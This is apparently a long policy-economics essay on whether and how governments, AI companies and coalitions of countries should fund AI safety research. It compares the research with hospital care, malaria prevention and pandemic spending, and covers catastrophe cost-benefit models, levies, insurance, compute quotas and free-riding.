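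Saving a life costs far less in poor countries. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost per life saved at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children and $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, based these figures on grants it directed between 2022 and 2024.

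The table converts these prices into lives, assuming 25 QALYs per life, as in the hypothetical billion-dollar example, and an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. The right-hand column gives the chance that AI safety research would need to have of preventing the catastrophe to save as many people in expectation.

| Source of the price | Cost per life | Lives saved by $1 billion | Chance the research needs |
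|---|---|---|---|
| Main US transport figure | $11.8m | 85 | 0.26 in a million |
| Lowest US transport figure | $7m | 143 | 0.43 in a million |
| Hospital care at $100,000 per QALY | $2.5m | 400 | 1.2 in a million |
| NICE's limit | $0.84m to $1.18m | 850 to 1,190 | 2.6 to 3.6 in a million |
| GiveWell's top charities | $3,500 to $5,500 | 180,000 to 290,000 | 23 to 36 in a million |

The top two rows show how much officials think preventing a death is worth, and the others show what it costs or what a health service will pay. A programme that saves lives for $6 million each is worth its cost by the American figure, but spending the same money on hospital care would save more than twice as many people.

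The bottom row counts all 8 billion people alive, because anyone who counts children in Nigeria must also count everyone abroad whom an AI catastrophe would kill. The other rows count only the country's 330 million people. Supporters of AI safety research sometimes include foreign lives when arguing for it over hospital care, which makes their case much stronger. But the research must then also be compared with malaria prevention, which saves at least 450 times as many people per dollar as hospital care.

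A government probably could not buy $1 billion of malaria prevention at these prices. In 2025, GiveWell directed $303 million, or 71% of its total, to programmes outside its top charities, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). That left about $124 million for the top charities, an eighth of the $1 billion in the example.

Among the four rows that count only the country's own people, the required chance varies by a factor of about 14. Using Claxton's £13,000 would raise the required chance further, to 6.9 in a million. Estimates of what the research achieves vary far more, so the price of health care matters mainly to people who already put the chance at around one in a million.

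### The catastrophe package at health-care prices

Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life in their main calculation, but in a note they also price their package at $100,000 per QALY. They estimate that preventing a global catastrophe would save 14.6 billion years of American life if it would otherwise have killed everyone, or about 44 years per person. The rest of the calculation keeps the cautious assumptions of the main one:

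0.001 × $100,000 × 14.6 billion × 5/9 ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $412 billion.

The package costs $400 billion, or about $97,000 per year of life saved. Hospital care at $100,000 per year of life is almost as cost-effective. If the package cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, as Shulman and Thornley expect, its benefits are five times larger and each year of life costs about $19,000, far less than with hospital care.

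| Price of a QALY | Value if risk falls 0.1 points | Value if risk falls 0.5 points | Cut the $10bn AI part needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $412bn | $2,060bn | 0.0024 points |
| $50,000 | $206bn | $1,030bn | 0.0049 points |
| NICE's limit, £25,000 to £35,000 | $139bn to $194bn | $694bn to $972bn | 0.0051 to 0.0072 points |

Under the cost-effectiveness threshold Britain uses for medicines, the package still passes on the preferred estimate of 0.5 points but fails on the cautious estimate of 0.1 points.

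When the comparison counted lives, the AI spending had to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.0043 points to match the hospitals. It needs a smaller cut when the comparison counts years of life, because the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 44 years and each hospital patient gains only 25.

The near tie at $100,000 also depends on two assumptions. Shulman and Thornley count every year saved as a year in full health, though many people live with illness or disability. If an average year were worth less than 0.97 of a healthy one, the value would drop below $400 billion. They also discount all 44 years as if they arrived together at the end of the decade. Health economists normally discount each year from when it is lived, which would reduce the $412 billion to roughly $130 billion at 7%, or about $330 billion at 3% throughout. The preferred cut of 0.5 points would pass at either rate.

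NICE doesn't use a single price either. For some treatments of ultra-rare diseases, it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, partly because medicines for very few patients are hard to develop and test. At those prices, the package would be worth $555 billion to $1.7 trillion on the cautious estimate. A supporter of AI safety could ask for the same allowance, since catastrophes are also rare and hard to study. But NICE still requires evidence that the medicine works, and nobody can run a trial, even a small one, to test whether a programme has prevented a catastrophe.

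### How good the evidence is

Spending on each of these goods requires two estimates, of how much harm to expect and of how much the money would reduce it.

| Good | Harm expected without the spending | Effect of the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital care and malaria prevention | Counted in patients and deaths | Measured in trials |
| Pandemic preparation | Estimated from a few past pandemics | Partly measured, for instance for vaccines |
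| Climate policy | Calculated with models of climate and economic damage | Emissions measured, avoided damage modelled |
| AI safety research | Judged by experts and forecasters | Measured in tests of models, judged for catastrophes |

The value of pandemic spending can be estimated from past pandemics. An October 2020 estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year, and they think a one-fifth reduction is easily achievable. Lowering the yearly risk by that much, or 0.2 percentage points, is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The measures they propose cost about $30 billion a year. The $16 trillion estimate may be too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

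The case for pandemic spending has an advantage over the case for AI safety because it doesn't depend on opinions about unprecedented events. But the frequency of pandemics is still uncertain. One event in 100 years is statistically compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from 0.03% to 5.6%. If the risk is 1%, pandemic measures would have to remove 19% of it, or about 0.2 percentage points, just to cover their cost, and whether they would remove that much is a judgement. At the low end of the range, the entire risk is smaller than 0.2 points. Past pandemics also don't show how likely an engineered one is.

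Economists assess climate policy with models that turn emissions into warming, warming into lost output, and lost output into a present value. Physicists can test the early steps against measurements, but the economic damage from extreme warming is much less certain. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) criticizes most such studies for concentrating on likely outcomes and neglecting catastrophic ones. Even so, a climate official can count the tonnes of carbon dioxide a policy avoids and multiply them by an estimated harm per tonne. AI safety has no such unit because nobody can convert test results into catastrophic risk.

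Phillips-Robins's advice to give very uncertain estimates less weight can change how programmes rank. Suppose most public programmes return between a tenth of their cost and ten times their cost, and a typical one returns its cost. Suppose also that analysts estimate a return of 20 times the cost for each of two programmes. One estimate comes from good trials and is probably within 25% of the truth, while the other could easily be wrong by a factor of 30. Using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what is known about programmes in general gives an expected return of about 18 times the cost for the well-studied programme and about 2.5 times for the other.

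Supporters of AI safety research can reply that it shouldn't be grouped with ordinary programmes. Governments have spent little on it, so the best projects may still be unfunded, and preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more than ten times its cost. This reply has some force, but it rests on another judgement rather than on the record of past programmes. A fair ranking should therefore lower the AI estimate, though nobody knows by how much.

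### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that a programme is too small to make the country noticeably richer or poorer. That assumption fails when a society pays to prevent several great disasters. Martin and Pindyck show this with a simple case in which two disasters are certain to strike at the same future date, and each halves whatever consumption people have then. If risk aversion, *η*, is 2, people would give up 40% of their consumption now and at that date to avert one disaster, but only 60%, not 80%, to avert both.

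If averting each disaster costs 35%, each project is worth doing on its own. Total welfare (closer to zero is better) is −5 if people do nothing, −4.62 if they avert one disaster and −4.73 if they avert both. The best choice is therefore to avert one and accept the other. After paying 35% once, people have so little left that paying again would lower their welfare more than the second disaster would.

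Their general rule needs two numbers for each catastrophe. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to avert it, and *τ* the share it would actually have to give up. Each is then restated in terms of wellbeing:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1.

Society should avert the set of catastrophes that makes

(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s)

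as large as possible. The benefits add up but the costs multiply, so each further project has to clear a higher bar.

Suppose *η* is 3, averting the first of two catastrophes is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, and averting the second is worth 20% and costs 10%. Then *B* is 5.25 and *K* is 0.56 for the first catastrophe, and *B* is 0.56 and *K* is 0.23 for the second.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Result |
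|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.56 / 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Both | 6.81 / (1.56 × 1.23) | 3.53 |
| First only | 6.25 / 1.56 | 4.00 |

The second project is worth twice its cost on its own, but society does better without it. Once the first is under way, the second is worth adding only if its *B* divided by its *K* exceeds 6.25, which is 1 plus the first project's *B*, and the ratio is only 2.4.

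Starting with the best single project and then adding the next best can also miss the best combination. In another of their examples, averting the worst of three catastrophes scores 1.33 and averting all three scores 1.37, but averting the two lesser ones scores 1.41. In general, a government has to compare every combination, and seven catastrophes have 128 combinations.

Martin and Pindyck compare seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. AI isn't on the list, and they stress that their figures are rough. They assume that averting each danger would cost 1% to 4% of consumption, and they expect a climate catastrophe about once in 250 years, with a 20% loss of consumption. If *η*, their measure of risk aversion, is 2, society should avert all of them except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. If *η* is 4,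 it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare and very severe losses.

AI safety research at its present scale is too small to cause this problem. Even $10 billion over a decade is about 0.005% of American consumption. But a small project can still need a higher ratio of benefits to costs if the country also undertakes large ones. If the country averted the five dangers that the rule selects at *η* = 2, a small AI programme would need benefits of at least 1.45 times its cost, measured while the other dangers remained. At *η* = 4, it would need 4.8 times. No government spends on anything like that scale, so the ordinary test is adequate for now. It wouldn't be adequate for a budget like the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, which would make almost every other protection harder to afford.

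In this model, disasters make people poorer, so the threat of one raises the value of preventing another, since people value each remaining dollar more. Other extinction risks instead lower the value of preventing extinction from AI, because people saved from AI may die in another disaster anyway. Jones suggests accounting for these risks by discounting the future more heavily, and expects them to have little effect if they are small.

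If humanity faces two independent extinction risks of 10% each, its chance of survival is 81%. Removing one risk raises that chance to 90%, a gain of 9 percentage points, and removing the other raises it to 100%, a gain of 10. Reducing one extinction risk therefore makes reducing the other slightly more valuable, whereas the opposite happens with Martin and Pindyck's large losses of income.

### Counting deaths as well as lost income

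Martin and Pindyck's first model deals mainly with lost consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), they add disasters that kill some people and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They convert a death into an equivalent loss of consumption using the value of a statistical life, which they put at seven times lifetime consumption. With *η* at 2, a death is as bad as losing 87.5% of consumption for life.

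In the paper's cautious case, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With *η* at 3, Americans would give up about 10% of consumption every year to end this threat. Without the risk of economic crises, they would give up only about 6%, because crises leave people poorer and so make them value avoiding further losses more. Ending the crises alone would be worth about 23% of consumption. By the paper's formulas, ending both threats would be worth about 29%, less than the sum of their separate values.

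The 4% death rate is much higher than the historical record supports. Martin and Pindyck take it from the Spanish flu of 1918 and 1919, but the usual American count is about 675,000 deaths in a population of just over 100 million, or 0.65%. At that rate, their formula makes ending pandemics worth about 1.8% of consumption a year instead of 10%. This is still around $250 billion, compared with the $8 billion they give as the whole 2018 budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency. The $250 billion is the value of eliminating pandemics completely, so a real programme would justify less spending.

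A pandemic every 50 years that kills 0.65% of Americans would cause about 43,000 deaths a year on average. Ord's estimate of a 1.05% chance of AI catastrophe per decade implies about 350,000 American deaths a year on average, if the catastrophe kills everyone. AI would therefore rank first by expected deaths. But if Ord's estimate were ten times too high, which nothing observed so far rules out, AI would rank below pandemics.

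### Patients with names

Many people feel that a government should help a patient who is dying now before it reduces a small risk to millions. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public will send money for a named child who needs an operation (an identified life), but hardly anyone will mourn if lower taxes let hospitals decline and a few more people die (statistical lives).

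Researchers disagree about how strongly people favor a named victim over statistical ones. In 2007 the psychologists Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and let them donate some of it to fight hunger. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics gave $1.14. A replication with about 1,000 people, published in 2023, found no such difference. Both experiments describe how people give, so they can't show how a government should choose.

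The argument also applies only partly to budgets. When a parliament funds next year's hospital care, most of the patients haven't fallen ill yet, so their lives are statistical too. A duty to named people supports treating those already on a waiting list, but not favouring hospital budgets in general over safety research.

A better argument for funding treatment is that each patient has a far stronger claim to help than anyone outside the hospital. Each of the 400 patients in the billion-dollar example will die without treatment, whereas the research might remove a risk of one in 100,000 from each other person. On this view, which is close to giving priority to the worst-off, the government should compare people's claims one by one and never add them up.

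Refusing to add up small reductions in individual risk can mean rejecting programmes that save many lives. Suppose a road safety programme would remove a one in 100,000 chance of death from each of 330 million people, with accidents striking independently. It would save about 3,300 people who would otherwise die, just like the 400 patients. Most governments accept such programmes, and they seem right to.

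The road programme is practically certain to save about 3,300 lives. Research against an AI catastrophe might save the same number in expectation, but it has a 99.999% chance of saving nobody. A minister who chose the roads could tell the patients' families that thousands of other people are alive because of the programme, while a minister who chose the research could tell them only that it had a very small chance of saving anyone. People who think the state owes citizens that kind of justification have a reason to favour the hospitals over the research, and expected value doesn't account for it. The same reason applies to any protection against a rare disaster, including asteroid defence, so it can't be decisive unless governments should give up those protections too.

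### Present harms from AI and future ones

Safety research also competes with work on harms AI already causes. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They accused the letter of dwelling on hypothetical dangers and ignoring worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in few hands. A *Nature* editorial that June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a similar complaint. Heidy Khlaaf's objection to unquantified talk of extinction is part of the same dispute.

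Part of the complaint is about evidence and fairness. Wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition errors are real injuries, and officials can count them and test remedies. Such errors can also fall hardest on people who already face discrimination, while extinction would affect everyone. These are good reasons to fund work on present harms, and much of that work would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But they don't show that it does more good per dollar than research on catastrophes. That comparison would require estimates of how many wrongful arrests or lost jobs a programme prevents and how bad each is compared with a death.

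Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the other part of this claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic threats made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harm. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harm than about catastrophe.

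The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about what the public cares about, at least in the short term. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines. They didn't test whether years of coverage change what journalists report or how ministers use their time, which is what many critics worry about.

Unlike concern, a dollar can be spent only once. If a science ministry has a fixed sum for AI, a grant for research on deceptive models leaves less for studies of biased hiring software. How much this matters depends on where the money comes from. Research on present harms loses no funding if the extra money for catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to drones.

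Some projects, such as work on containing agents, address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Methods for finding out why a model gave an answer may help to detect discrimination as well as deception. A ministry can give such projects priority without settling which kind of harm matters more. The choice is harder for projects that would help only in a catastrophe, such as research on controlling systems far more capable than any that exist, because the ministry has only estimates to use when weighing them against work on hiring software or hospital care.

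## Who should pay: governments, other countries or AI companies

Money for safety research doesn't have to come out of the same budget as hospital care. A government can reasonably ask AI companies to share the cost because they build the systems that the research would make safer, and it can ask other countries because their people would benefit too.

### Why companies may buy too little safety

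A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) attributes this to high upfront costs and to findings spilling over to competitors. A rival that copies a published method for reducing deception gets a safer product and can spend the money it saved on a stronger model. A company can prevent this by keeping its findings secret, but then its research doesn't make other companies' systems safer.

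Optimism makes the problem worse. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse", in which the company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release a dangerous system. If four companies hold back and a fifth releases its system, the public faces the risk the fifth was willing to take.

The people protected by a company's safety research also don't pay the company for it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $1 billion on research that cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. That would protect one 100,000th of the company's value, or $10 million, so the company would lose $990 million. In the invented billion-dollar example, the same reduction in risk saves 3,300 of the country's people in expectation, worth $23 billion at $7 million each, so the benefit to the country far exceeds the cost of the research.

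The threat of lawsuits doesn't close this gap, because a court can't take more from a company than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it could cause more damage than it could pay for. Lawsuits would also be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### How much research is efficient

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, since it benefits people who didn't pay for it and one person's safety leaves no less for anyone else. With a private good such as bread, each buyer compares the price with their own benefit. One unit of a public good benefits everybody at once, so the benefits have to be added up. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that the supply is efficient when

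*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + ... + *MB*ₙ = *MC*

where *MB*ᵢ is what one more unit is worth to person *i* and *MC* is what that unit costs.

In the invented example below, each research project costs $100 million. The table shows what each project is worth to two companies and to the public.

| Project | Company A | Company B | The public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120m | $60m | $400m | $580m |
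| Second | $70m | $40m | $250m | $360m |
| Third | $40m | $20m | $120m | $180m |
| Fourth | $20m | $10m | $50m | $80m |

Funding three projects is efficient, because the third is worth more than $100 million in total and the fourth is worth less. Without public money or a cost-sharing agreement, A pays for only the first project, and B pays for nothing because it benefits from A's project anyway. If the two could agree to share costs, they would also fund the second, which is worth $110 million to them together. Nobody would fund the third without public money.

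### The case for leaving the cost to companies

AI companies create the risk, and most people think a chemical firm should pay to make its own plant safe. There is also an economic reason for AI companies to pay. If taxpayers cover the cost of making AI safe, AI costs its makers less than it costs society, so they will build too much of it.

Companies also profit from some kinds of safety. Customers avoid products that deceive them or delete their files, and Trout finds that market pressure already helps legal liability prevent accidents that harm a company's own customers. He sees much more need for outside pressure to prevent catastrophes that harm other people.

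Public money may therefore replace private money instead of adding to it, which economists call crowding out. If the government in the example pays for the first project, A no longer has a reason to fund anything, because the second project is worth only $70 million to it. The country still gets one project, and taxpayers have in effect given A $100 million. To get all three projects this way, the government would have to pay $300 million.

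With matching grants, the government could get the same three projects for only $90 million. It could leave the first project to A, add $30 million to A's $70 million for the second, and add $60 million to A's $40 million for the third. But A would have good reason to understate what each project is worth to it, and officials couldn't easily check.

Crowding out is probably weaker in practice than in this example, because governments and companies want partly different research. A company gains from making its chatbot harder to misuse and would probably fund that work anyway. It has much less reason to pay for independent tests of its own claims, or for methods that mainly help its rivals. The objection is therefore a better reason to choose public projects carefully than to fund none.

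### What companies spend on safety

The best current figure comes from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in one week of July 2026, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

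Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on it in six months, which is eight times the rate at which Britain funds AISI.

That estimate could be far off. It applies one week's share to half a year, and to a spending category that also includes routine internal use. Gan notes that the staff who sorted the computing jobs labelled them on a best-effort basis. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that measuring computing power leaves out safety research that relies mostly on people, and that AI companies have no standard method for these measurements. Data from a single week also can't show whether a company spends less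 when governments spend more (crowding out).

Some safety costs aren't research spending. According to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay may have cost more than a large research grant, but no count of safety spending includes it.

Companies' promises are an even worse guide than these figures. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible for the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, and says Anthropic will let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. If several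 companies published these figures using the same method, governments would have a much better idea of what private money already covers.

### Three ways to make companies pay

A company may accept a cost if its rivals must bear it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company won't slow development unless the whole industry does. Company B in the example takes the same position, and a rule that binds every company removes its reason for doing so.

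Jones raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would be fairly easy to collect because chips are physical objects that a few firms make. The sums involved are also large. A 1% levy on Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 would have raised about $90 million, roughly AISI's annual budget.

But much of the tax would fall on firms that build no frontier models. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. To collect $1 billion from them, a government would therefore have to raise more than $2 billion in total. The tax would also make computing for safety research more expensive. And parliament would still have to choose between research and hospitals, since it could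 spend the revenue on either.

Compulsory insurance would instead charge companies according to the danger they create. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, refuse the worst and fund safety research. But insurance also gives companies less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay for the damage (economists call this moral hazard). Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

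Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks a narrow mandate could achieve this. Leading developers would have to insure against catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies usually exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer they own together. A single insurer wouldn't have to underprice risks to win customers from competitors, and joint owners lose money when one of them is careless. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, since it would then be insuring itself.

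Insurance is weakest for the largest accidents. If the policy pays out at most $50 billion, the insurer loses the same amount from a $50 billion accident as from the death of everyone in the country. It therefore has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident, though precautions against the smaller one may also make the larger one less likely. To set the price, the insurer also needs a probability that nobody can estimate well. Trout looks for precedents in how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and cyber attacks, but all of these had happened before.

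Governments could also require companies to spend a fixed share of their resources on safety. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of computing power for safety research that outsiders can see. Companies would fund this work directly, so governments would not have to take the money from health care.

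A quota of computing power for safety research would be hard to enforce. As Gan points out, cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some projects are both. A company could meet its quota by relabelling work it already does. A quota would also favour experiments that use many chips over work that needs people. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside audits but sets no amount of computing power for safety.

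A levy seems the best of the three for research that every company could use, because a public body could choose the projects and publish the results. Insurance is better suited to accidents that are serious but small enough for an insurer to survive. Required shares would be attractive if outsiders could check them, but they currently can't.

### Customers or capability research

A company that has to pay can still choose whether to take the extra computing power for safety from its customers or from research on stronger models. Gan compares the two options by how much each reduces danger per unit of service customers lose.

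The company in his model starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If it takes computing power for safety research from customers, they get worse service during the 18-month dangerous period, but new models arrive on time. If it takes it from capability research, customers keep their service but wait longer for better models. That delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also prolongs exposure at each level.

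The delay can also make customers wait longer for more computing power. When the dangerous period ends, the company no longer needs capability research, which frees half its computing power. If customers can use all of that half at once, their share rises from 45% to 95%, and they go without that increase for every month of delay. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the company built the hardware for training, a delay harms them much less. The table compares the sources for a small increase in safety computing, with taking it from customers set at 100.

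| Where the computing power comes from | Danger removed | Service lost | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed power | 125 | 168 | 74 |
| Capability research, if they can use none | 125 | 94 | 133 |

Taking computing power from customers therefore does less harm than taking it from capability research in one case and more in the other. The harm is equal if customers end up with 63.5% of the computing power. The comparison also depends on the amount taken, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less left. Once customers have given up about 30% of the service they would have received during the dangerous period, taking computing power from capability research does less harm, even if customers can use everything it frees.

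The share of its computing power that a company already uses for research also matters. When research has most of it, taking some away causes little delay. Gan finds that above a share of about 64%, research is the cheaper source of computing power, regardless of how much customers can use later. He applies this to Anthropic, whose accounts show that at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The remaining 73% includes serving free users. Excluding them leaves about 66%, which still includes internal use, so the conclusion that Anthropic should slow its research rests on a thin margin.

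The 75% starting chance of losing control comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Like the model's other risk figures, it is a scenario assumption, not an estimate of the real danger. The break-even share stays at 63.5% if the starting chance is 25%, but it depends on the research working. If the research is less than about 14% as productive as assumed, customers are the cheaper source even if they can use none of the freed power.

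The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, a rate Gan assumes rather than measures. Under one plausible assumption the break-even share falls to 43%, so the cut should always fall on customers. Under another it exceeds 100%, so the cut should always fall on capability research. His comparison is most useful for showing what a regulator would have to find out. It leaves out money and covers only one company, using a 12-month limit on delay to represent its rivals.

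### Sharing the cost between countries

Countries face the same problem as companies A and B. Suppose a programme costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A cut of that size is worth $646 billion to the United States on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, so the programme would fail an American cost-benefit test.

The programme can pass a cost-benefit test if other countries join. For example, if the partners have 700 million people who each value a small cut in risk half as highly as an American does, the programme is worth $685 billion to them and $1.33 trillion to the whole coalition. If each side pays in proportion to its benefit, the United States contributes $485 billion for a net gain of $161 billion, and the partners contribute $515 billion for a net gain of $170 billion.

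With a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the same cut is worth $1.61 trillion to the United States alone, so the country should pay for the programme even without partners. But partners who know this can refuse to contribute and still get the protection.

This is free-riding, and it can also undermine a coalition of countries that benefit equally. Suppose ten countries share the $1.33 trillion of benefits equally, at $133 billion each. The table shows what happens as countries leave and the others divide the cost.

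| Countries paying | Cost to each | Gain to each payer | Gain to each country that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100bn | $33bn | – |
| 9 | $111bn | $22bn | $133bn |
| 8 | $125bn | $8bn | $133bn |
| 7 | $143bn | Loss of $10bn | $133bn, if the programme continues |

Suppose ten countries fund a programme that can survive two of them leaving but not three. Each country would rather be one of the two that leave than one of the eight that stay. One remedy is a treaty under which no country pays unless all ten do, so that none can leave and keep the benefit. This works only if countries believe the programme would be cancelled when one of them left. If two left, the other eight might continue anyway, because they would still gain from it.

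Existing joint funding is too small to show whether countries would share a large cost. Britain and Australia pool money in the £27 million Alignment Project without a treaty, but outsiders can't tell whether the partners contribute much money or mostly just endorse it.

National budgets don't fit the usual pattern of free-riding either. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why the largest members of NATO bore a disproportionate share of its costs. The country with the most to gain will pay for some defence whatever the others do, so smaller allies can rely on it. By contrast, Britain spends several times as much as the United States on government testing of AI, with about a fifth of the people. The United States may be relying on Britain, or on the American companies' own safety work. But it is at least as likely that the two governments disagree about how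 much the research is worth, and a cost-sharing treaty would not settle that.
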